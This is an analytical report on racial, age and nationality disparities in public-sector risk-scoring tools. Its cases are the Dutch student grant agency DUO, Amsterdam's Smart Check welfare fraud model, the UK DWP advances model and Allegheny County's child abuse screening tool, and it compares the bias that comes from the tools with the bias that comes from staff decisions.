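| Outcome | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Selection for a check, all students | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Selection within the high-risk group | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Selection within the low-risk group | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Selection within the unknown-risk group | 2.3 | 1.0 |

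The low-risk group combines the medium, low and very low categories. Staff selected only about 60 low-risk students and 40 with an unknown risk in 2019, so that year's ratios for these two groups are not reliable evidence of how staff behaved.

In 2014, students with a non-European migration background were 11 times (2.0 × 5.5) as likely as students of Dutch origin to be labelled high-risk and then selected for a check. The ratio for all checks was lower because staff also selected students from the other risk groups, where the disparity was much smaller. The next table separates these two routes to a check. Its figures for students of Dutch origin are estimates derived from the published ratios.

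| 2014 | Non-European migration background | Dutch origin | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grant holders | 54,700 | 178,300 | |
| High-risk label | 15,400 (28.2%) | about 25,100 (14.1%) | 2.0 |
| High-risk label and selected | 1,774 (3.24%) | about 525 (0.29%) | 11 |
| Selected from the other groups | 244 (0.45%) | about 505 (0.28%) | 1.6 |
| All selected | 2,018 (3.69%) | about 1,030 (0.58%) | 6.4 |

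About half of the selected students of Dutch origin came from outside the high-risk group, compared with an eighth of those with a non-European migration background. The overall ratio is therefore a roughly equally weighted average of 11 and 1.6, or about 6.4. The published figure of 6.2 is slightly lower because it covers only the 2,810 students whose checks had a known result. The table also includes about 370 others, some of whom refused the visit or were not at home.

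The formula that splits a decision into a tool factor and a staff factor shows, from the same counts, that manual selection added much more to the disparity than the score did. If staff had selected students from each risk group at that group's average rate, regardless of origin, the score alone would have produced a ratio of about 1.7. If both populations had instead been spread equally across the risk groups, but staff had selected them at the rates they actually did, the ratio would have been about 3.9.

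Staff worked from the highest score down. Students with a non-European migration background made up 43.5% of the very-high category but 31.2% of the high one, so following the list would have led staff to select disproportionately many of them from the combined high-risk group. But this cannot account for most of the disparity. They made up 73.9% of the high-risk students whom staff selected, but only 57.5% even of students on the lowest vocational courses who lived within a kilometre of their parents, a group generally near the top of the list.

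Testing the risk score on its own could have cleared it of bias in 2019. Students with a non-European migration background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label, yet staff selected them 3.6 times as often. The first ratio was low because DUO often did not know where the parents of students born outside Europe lived, and it gave students a score of 0 when this information was missing. Among students whose risk was known, 48% of those with a non-European migration background got a high-risk label, compared with 34% of everyone else. A tester would have reached opposite conclusions about the score depending on whether they included students with unknown risk.

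### Work instructions as a source of bias

Algorithm Audit found no indication that the prejudice of individual officials caused the disparity in manual selection. This is weak evidence that prejudice played no part, because explaining the disparity was outside the scope of the study. The auditors used group totals, documents and staff workshops, but did not compare how individual officials treated similar students. The lists also showed each student's name. The earlier report warned that this could lead to unconscious bias and suggested hiding names from those making the selection.

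The rules could also have produced a disparity without any prejudice. DUO had a sensible reason for exempting student houses. When it checked 366 students living in them in Groningen in 2013, it found little misuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties. But the exemption could still shift checks onto other groups.

In an invented example, a list contains 100 high-risk students of Dutch origin, 60 of whom live in student houses, and 100 with a non-European migration background, 20 of whom do. An official removes the students in student houses, who are exempt, and picks 10% of the rest without looking at anyone's name. She selects 4 students of Dutch origin and twice as many, 8, with a non-European migration background.

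This exemption is unlikely to explain the whole disparity in DUO's high-risk group. To produce a ratio of 5.5 by itself, it would have had to remove at least 82% of the high-risk students of Dutch origin, even if it removed nobody with a non-European migration background. That seems implausible, because many students in the group had registered near their parents. The auditors did not have figures on how many students of each origin lived in student houses, so the exemption's contribution is unknown.

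Another possible cause is that DUO counted distance twice. It gave students who lived near their parents a higher score, then instructed staff to look for those students again. In 2014, students in the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to be selected. Algorithm Audit calls this a strong overreaction by staff and thinks the instructions are the obvious cause.

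The comparison does not quite prove that. The score ranks students, so the chance of selection need not rise in proportion to it. Even if staff had ignored the instructions and taken the top 1% of the list, students with high scores would have been selected far more often than their scores alone suggest. Still, using a criterion in both steps makes it hard to know how much weight it has, and the auditors sensibly recommend using each criterion only once.

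Following other instructions, staff looked at whether students lived with relatives and how much floor space each resident had. These checks would have affected students with a non-European migration background more if they more often lived with relatives or in crowded flats. The regional agreements with contractors could have had a similar effect if DUO bought more visits per grant holder in cities where more of these students lived. The auditors did not measure either effect.

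### What the visits found

Of the 2,810 students whose checks had a known result in 2014, 1,570 turned out to be using the grant properly. Students with a non-European migration background made up 45.5% of these and were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found no misuse. (One passage in the addendum gives 40.5%, but only 45.5% fits the other counts.) This ratio measures the burden on innocent students better than the selection ratio does.

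DUO found misuse by the other 1,240 students, 86.3% of whom had a non-European migration background. Algorithm Audit says this share is largely the result of DUO checking too many of these students, since the more students DUO checked from a group, the more misuse it found there.

Extra checks can explain why DUO found more cases of misuse among students with a non-European migration background, but not why it found misuse in a larger share of its checks on them. The published counts imply that DUO found misuse by about 60% of the checked students in this group and about 17% of all other checked students. If staff had merely selected students from this group on weaker grounds, we would expect its share to be lower than that of the others. Misuse may have been more common among the students selected from this group, or the signs of misuse may have been more reliable for them. Contractors or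 DUO may also have judged similar evidence against them more harshly. The auditors could not investigate whether the visits were biased, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

The true rates of misuse in the two populations therefore remain unknown. They cannot be estimated from the students DUO checked, because staff did not choose those students at random. The random sample for 2014 is too small to provide a reliable estimate. It contains 387 students, including perhaps 85 with a non-European migration background. At the average misuse rate of 3.6%, only about three of those 85 would have misused the grant.

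Across all grant holders, the same rate implies that very roughly 9,000 were misusing the grant. DUO found 1,240, so most misuse probably went undetected, and the students it caught may not resemble those it missed.

DUO judged its process by how often the checks found misuse. In 2014, 38.9% of them did, more than ten times the rate in the random sample. But that figure does not show whether the process treated groups fairly, or how much of the success came from the risk score and how much from the staff's own selection.

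Appeals did not add to the disparity. Students with a non-European migration background made up between 79% and 85% of those who appealed in the four years studied, roughly their share of the students accused of misuse. Algorithm Audit reports that appeals succeeded equally often regardless of origin. But equal success rates could not undo the earlier disparity, and an appeal could not help a student who had been visited unnecessarily and then cleared.

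### Testing the score without data on origin

Few organisations can ask a national statistics office for help. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the bias in DUO's score without data on students' origin. Several of them worked at the foundation that had carried out the original audit, and the paper also presents a software package for such tests.

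Their method sorts students into clusters using only education, age and distance. It starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which high-risk labels vary most, as long as the new clusters are large enough. An algorithm that searches for differences will find some by chance, so the researchers built the clusters from 80% of the data and used the remaining 20% to test whether the differences were statistically significant.

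They applied the method to the 214,599 students in 2014 whose risk was known, and found three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | High-risk label | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3: mainly vocational students, often near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

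The method did not use the last column to form the clusters. The researchers estimated it afterwards from the statistics office's totals to check whether the method had picked out the group that the first audit found to be at a disadvantage, and it had. Without those totals, an auditor would have seen only that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, and would have needed other knowledge to suspect a link with migration background. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the clusters as a starting point for human experts, not as proof of discrimination.

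The test was also easier than most. DUO calculated its score almost entirely from the three characteristics that the researchers used for clustering, so the clusters largely reproduce the scoring table, and anyone with that table could have seen the same pattern. The method would be more useful for a tool whose formula the auditor does not know.

The bigger limitation in this case is that Holstege and colleagues tested only the score and not manual selection, which accounted for most of the disparity. An auditor could run the same method on the staff's selections, and might find that they chose many vocational students who lived near their parents. But two students with the same type of education, age group and distance from their parents always fall in the same cluster. If staff were more likely to select one of them because of a name, a relative or a work instruction, the method could not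 detect it.

### Apology, compensation and the end of the risk profile

The criteria had been public since 2012, through letters to parliament and court cases. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO in the early years that the criteria might be biased. DUO re-examined the score after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many parents of fraud. It checked for direct discrimination and found none, but apparently did not consider indirect discrimination.

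In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases (97.6%) had a migration background. Clients of a few lawyers are not a representative sample, and the share among all students who appealed turned out to be lower. Still, the disparity was real, and nobody at DUO had measured it. After questions in parliament, DUO stopped using the risk profile that year and switched to random checks.

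The education minister and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, more than two months before the statistics office delivered its figures. The government later announced €61 million in compensation. Holstege and colleagues report that DUO had scored more than 350,000 students over the years but checked only a small fraction of them. The Dutch privacy regulator carried out its own investigation and also found the selection discriminatory.

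Under EU law, a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Preventing misuse of grants is a legitimate aim. DUO would have struggled to show that its practice was appropriate and necessary, since it had not documented why it chose its criteria, and its own random sample in 2017 did not support using the score on vocational students.

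The Netherlands restored the basic grant for students in higher education in 2023–24, so DUO again has a much larger population to check. If DUO wants to use a risk profile again, Algorithm Audit recommends that it test the criteria on a larger random sample and review the work instructions as well as the score.

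## Welfare fraud models in Amsterdam and the UK: tests before and during live use

DUO scored students for a decade without measuring the effect on students of different origins. Amsterdam's welfare department tested its fraud model for bias before using it on real cases, corrected the bias it found, and then found a different bias in a live pilot. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has repeatedly found disparities in a model that flags requests for benefit advances. It still uses the model, partly on the grounds that a member of staff makes every final decision.

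### What Smart Check scored

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding an error.

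Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. If the score was above 0.56, the model labelled the application "investigation-worthy". According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and someone else decided on the benefit. The city also planned training and written instructions to prevent automation bias.

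Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that these labels depended on subjective judgement.

### How the city measured and corrected bias

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

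| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on every measure except the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose the false positive share, in the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

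To see how the model would perform on newer cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

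The city tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data. In an invented example, the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom staff labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom got that label. A model trained on these data can learn to give higher scores to people with characteristics common in the second group. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50 investigation-worthy cases. The other Western cases count as 0.83 and the other non-Western cases as 1.25, so each group still adds up to 100. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, which makes the model less likely to rely on proxies for it.

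After reweighting, the false positive shares for the two nationality groups were almost equal. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, the last measure in the table, grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports also found that the gap between parents and other applicants had widened. The city had not tested for bias against parents, and it did not try to correct the bias against men.

In its register entry, the Municipality of Amsterdam claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating. An internal test had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. Both claims were still in the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the city abandoned the model.

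### Why the live pilot gave a different result

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check in a 2023 pilot. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project that November. The city put the project's cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

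The sources conflict on how the model was compared with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. But according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the model was compared with how caseworkers had performed on earlier applications.

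Chance could explain the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from about 0.92 to 1.61, which includes 1, meaning equal rates. A relative gap of 22% would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men.

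The applicants may also have changed, since the earlier test used applications more than a year old. Live applications contained far fewer cases worth investigating than the training data did. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people.

A lower share of cases worth investigating does not easily explain why the bias changed direction, though. The figures in the table imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If reweighting gave both groups a false positive share of 14%, the model would have been flagging 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. If those rates had stayed the same in the pilot while 90% of each group needed no investigation, the false positive shares would have risen to 24% for Dutch applicants and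 31% for non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot, however, Dutch applicants had the higher share. Something else must have changed, such as the circumstances of each group's applicants.

The way staff handled flagged cases could explain the bias seen in the pilot. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the application had not needed investigating. In the earlier test, experts made that judgement with no consequences for the applicant, while in the pilot it was part of live casework. If staff more readily dismissed flags on women and Dutch nationals, the model would appear to make more mistakes about them. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often before the model existed, which fits the idea that staff judgements shaped both results but could be a coincidence. To find out, the city could have asked staff to judge a mix of flagged and unflagged applications without seeing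 the model's label, and compared their decisions by group.

The test on old applications was still useful because it exposed a large disparity by nationality without putting anyone through an investigation. But it could not guarantee that the correction would work for new applicants and live casework, as the pilot showed before the city used the model more widely. Staff review did not remedy the harm the city was measuring, because a needless investigation burdens the applicant even if staff then award the benefit.

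### Objections from welfare recipients in Amsterdam

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide discrimination against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge people by data on past behaviour.

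Amnesty International likewise opposes public bodies using AI for such decisions. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) offers claimants, lawyers and judges scientific and legal arguments for challenging risk profiling in high-risk areas. Reassurances about safeguards may not persuade many claimants. A study of benefit recipients, reported in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI.

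Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that cancelling it was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process was discriminatory and says the council had always said so. One can therefore object to Smart Check without defending the caseworkers, whose bias the city needed to address whether or not it kept the model.

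### The UK model and the case for using it

Universal Credit is the UK's largest benefit apart from the state pension. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance of up to the full amount. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, an average of about £570. Since around 2022 DWP has used a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that a request is fraudulent. The model refers requests it rates as high-risk to an employee, who approves or refuses them.

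DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, explains that reviewers are not shown the risk score or told that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in some low-risk requests. This is a better safeguard against automation bias than in the hiring experiments, where reviewers saw the tool's recommendations. But reviewers may still treat every request as suspicious if they know that most were referred by some fraud control.

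DWP makes a reasonable case for checking only some claims. It used to require all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, and returning to that would delay far more legitimate claimants than selective checking does. Dropping checks altogether would encourage fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported about 100,000 fraudulent advance claims over 18 months, worth an estimated £100–150 million.

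The wider figures for benefit fraud give less support to this model. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments in 2025–26 at £6.7 billion, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit, down from 9.7% a year earlier. Most of that fall came from a drop in fraud involving earnings. Fraud and error on advances cost £60 million at most in 2024–25, less than 1% of Universal Credit overpayments that year.

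The savings that DWP can trace to the model are smaller still. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from DWP's most senior civil servant, reports that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Staff had refused around 7,000 of the requests it flagged, or roughly 2,300 a year. DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud. But its estimates of that fraud are imprecise, at £20–85 million for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25, and the model was only one of several new controls. The model may also have deterred fraud that isn't counted in its direct savings, so £5 million may understate its benefit. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to MPs in July 2026, discusses an assessment of the model's effectiveness, so the earlier figures may not be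 the latest.

### What the fairness analyses found

DWP had analysed the model for bias several times since at least July 2023, according to Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*. At first it told the public little about the results. It wrote in its annual report that they "do not present any immediate concerns", but did not publish them. The legal charity Public Law Project complained about this in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

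The charity obtained an 11-page analysis in late 2024 through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee then concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP promised to publish its analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*.

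*Universal Credit Advances Model*, the fairness assessment DWP published in July 2025, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The first two columns of figures below come from the assessment. The last column is the product of those two, which is the ratio for both steps combined.

| Group and comparison group | Referral | Refusal after referral | Referral and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
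| Aged 25–34, compared with 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54, compared with 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness, compared with no reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

DWP did not test the products for statistical significance, but it found all the other differences significant except the 0.97. The model was also 49 times as likely to refer people aged 66 and over as people aged 35 to 44. DWP rightly advises caution about that figure, because the older group makes up only 0.1% of the data and can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

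Age is the only characteristic in the table that UK equality law protects directly. DWP could not test the other protected characteristics, including sex and race, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about themselves. DWP warns against treating a reported illness as equivalent to disability, or a joint claim as equivalent to marriage.

DWP considers a result good if the referral and refusal ratios point in the same direction, because it thinks the model should refer people from each group in line with how common fraud is in that group. But the refusal ratio does not measure how common fraud is. If the model referred each group in exact proportion to its fraud and caught the same share of that fraud in every group, reviewers would refuse referrals from all groups equally often, and the refusal ratio would be 1. The ratio for non-UK nationals is close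 to that, at 0.97, yet DWP calls their result inconsistent. It calls the result for couples good, although reviewers refused their referrals only about a quarter as often as those of single claimants, which suggests the model referred too many couples.

DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It found "minimal concern of discrimination" and kept using the model in the meantime.

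### Can the final human decision cancel the disparity?

DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". Reviewers can prevent some wrongful refusals, but to cancel the disparity in referrals they would have to refuse people from the over-referred group much less often than others. For non-UK nationals, the refusal ratio would have to be about 0.44 to offset the referral ratio of 2.27. It was 0.97, so almost the whole disparity carried through to refusals.

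For example, suppose the model refers 100 of 10,000 requests from UK nationals and 227 of 10,000 from non-UK nationals, and reviewers refuse 40% of the referrals in each group. They refuse 40 UK nationals and approve 60 after an extra check, and they refuse 91 non-UK nationals and approve 136. Each reviewer may have treated both groups alike, yet non-UK nationals are 2.27 times as likely both to be refused and to face an extra check before being approved.

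Reviewers reduced the disparity for people aged 55 to 65, from 2.8 at referral to 1.6 after review, but increased it for people aged 16 to 24, from 1.67 to 2.0. The reduction did not help people in the older group who should never have been referred. Reviewers approved a larger share of the older group's referrals, so people in that group were more than 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to be reviewed and then paid.

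The referral causes some delay. DWP normally pays an advance on the day of the request, but people whom the model flagged and a reviewer approved had a median delay of one day. People subject to other fraud controls waited equally long. A day is short compared with the five-week wait, but it could matter to someone who has run out of money. The median also does not show how long the slowest cases took or whether some groups waited longer. Someone refused an advance can appeal or ask again, and DWP decides separately whether they are entitled to Universal Credit.

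These ratios still don't establish discrimination, because fraud may be more common in requests from some groups. DWP adds that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may look like those from a group the fraudster doesn't belong to. But the evidence that the referrals were correct is also weak. DWP counts a referral as correct whenever a reviewer refuses the advance, so this measure can't show whether the reviewers were right. If they demanded stronger proof from non-UK nationals, for example, the extra refusals would make the model look more accurate.

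*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), by the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), reaches a more favourable conclusion. The IMA, which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK after Brexit, visited DWP and saw classified information. It was satisfied that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor, and that the citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The published ratio covers all non-UK nationals, so it does not directly contradict the IMA's finding. But DUO's score did not use students' origin either, and leaving nationality out of a model cannot rule out a disparity by nationality.

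Outsiders can check little because DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often it is used. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that the model scores almost a million requests a year and that DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since fraudsters could exploit a list of risk factors, but publishing the number of people referred, refused and approved in each group would help them much less.

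DWP already has some of the data for a better test, because it sends reviewers a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed with high-risk ones. Refusal rates by group in that sample would help to show how much suspected fraud the model misses in each group, and whether its referrals are in proportion. So far DWP has published only an overall result, that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. It describes the comparison sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the model's success rate could be at most twice the sample's, so DWP presumably weighted the results or drew the same fraction of each kind. To check the reviewers, DWP could have a second reviewer decide a random selection of the same requests without seeing the first decision or the claimant's nationality.

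## Child abuse screening in Allegheny County: comparing staff, tool and both together

DWP has published what its reviewers do with the requests its model refers, but not what they would have decided without the model. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has records from before and after it gave its child abuse hotline staff a risk score. The records show that the tool alone would have sent investigators to Black families far more disproportionately than staff using the tool did. It is much less certain whether the tool also narrowed the earlier racial gap.

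### How the hotline uses the score

The hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate most other reports, which mainly concern neglect. About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but around half of the reports involve a Black child.

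Since August 2016, Allegheny County staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding which child abuse reports to investigate. A call screener takes down the details, looks up the family in the county's records, runs the tool and makes a recommendation. A supervisor then decides. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score.

The original version of the tool combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Both models gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score. If a girl scored 1 and 15 and her brother scored 10 and 3, staff saw 15. The county dropped the model that predicted repeat reports in late 2018. The tool uses records of earlier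 reports, court cases, jail and mental health services, among others, but does not use race.

The highest scores also trigger an investigation by default. In the original version, the county would investigate if any child's foster care score was 18 or more, unless a supervisor overrode the default and documented the reason. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that supervisors overrode the default for 21% of the children it covered.

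### Three racial gaps

The racial gap in screening is the percentage of reported Black children whom the county investigates minus the percentage of reported white children it investigates. Researchers can measure this gap for staff alone, for the tool alone and for staff using the tool. A county deciding whether to adopt the tool needs to compare staff alone with staff using it, while a county thinking of replacing its staff with the tool needs to compare the tool alone with staff using it.

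The two best-known studies of Allegheny County focus on different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues mainly compared the tool alone with staff using it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared staff before the tool with staff using it. The first study can therefore report that staff corrected the tool's disparity, and the second that the tool reduced the staff's, without contradiction.

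Cheng and colleagues originally put the gap at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 points for staff using it. Shortly before their paper appeared, the county told them that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis, and that the variable they had used to identify children contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of “How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions”*, repeated the calculations with new data from the county:

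| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, revised | Gap, original | Impact ratio, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, January 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points | 1.18 |
| Tool alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20.0 points | 1.36 |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9.0 points | 1.16 |

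The main finding holds in the revised figures, where the gap for the tool alone is still more than twice the gap for staff using it. But the gap fell by only 0.7 points after staff began using the tool, down from 2.3 in the original figures, so staff produced almost the same gap with the tool as without it.

The figures for the tool alone are hypothetical. Cheng and colleagues assumed that the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, partly because this would produce about as many investigations as staff had ordered. In the revised data, however, the rule would cover about 59% of the Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%.

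A stricter rule leads to the same conclusion. If the county had investigated only the children whose scores triggered the default, it would have investigated 27% of the children referred, and the gap would have been 11.7 points (32.5% against 20.8%), still well above the 7.1 points for staff using the tool.

### Why staff disagreed with the scores

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues watched call screeners and supervisors at work and interviewed 13 of them. Staff generally treated the score as one piece of information among many. In one case the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the call screener saw no use in an investigation. In another, the tool recommended no investigation of a mother accused of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The call screener planned to recommend one anyway because the allegation was serious and someone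 had made a similar report before.

Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. One pointed out that a family with private insurance goes to private therapists, whose records the county does not have. The county replies that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. That does not fully answer the complaint, because a poor family may also have more of the other records that raise a score.

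Five call screeners also tried to account for bias in who gets reported. One described a 15-year-old white boy who needed nine root canals. His dentist had spent five years trying to get him to come in, but had never reported the family. The screener thought this was because the boy was white. Several staff said they did not base decisions on a family's race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

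These accounts explain how staff could have narrowed the tool's gap without trying to, but they are weak evidence about what happened in 2016–18. The interviews took place three years later, when a newer version of the tool was in use. The researchers had also shown staff data on the racial gap before asking them to explain it.

In the original data, staff declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children despite scores of 15 or more. They investigated 13.1% of all Black children and about 19.5% of all white children despite scores below 15. (The paper's text gives 29.5% for white children, but only 19.5% fits its totals.) As a result, the share of Black children investigated was about 9 points lower than it would have been using the tool alone, and the share of white children about 2 points higher. Most of the 11-point reduction therefore came from investigating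 fewer Black children. In the revised data, the share investigated was lower than it would have been using the tool alone for both groups, by 17.7 points for Black children and 6.9 points for white children.

### Did the tool narrow the gap that staff had before?

Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Their basic model is

investigated = *a* × Black + *b* × After + *c* × (Black × After) + controls.

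"Black" is 1 if a report involves at least one Black child, and "After" is 1 if it came in after the county introduced the tool. The coefficient *a* is the racial gap before the tool, and *c* is the change in that gap. Without controls, the gap was 10.9 points before the tool and fell by 3.3 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.9 to 4.8). Among reports with the same risk score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1.

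This design assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, apart from changes the controls account for. The researchers checked the years before 2016 and found no consistent trend. But another reform around the same time could have produced the same result, and no comparison group of discretionary reports went without the tool.

For removals, meaning cases in which a child leaves home for foster care, the researchers had a comparison group. The county must investigate reports of abuse whatever the score, so the tool should not affect them. They therefore calculated

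(change in the removal gap for discretionary reports) − (change in the removal gap for mandatory reports).

The subtraction would cancel out the effect of any other county policy that affected both kinds of report equally. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier 3.5-point gap. The fall is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to almost no change. The simpler before-and-after comparison gives a more precise estimate, a fall of 1.9 points.

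The subtraction works only if the two removal gaps would otherwise have changed in parallel. They might not have, because most discretionary reports concern neglect. The opioid crisis, for example, mainly affected white communities and could have changed neglect cases more than abuse cases. The researchers controlled for reports that mentioned drugs or alcohol, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

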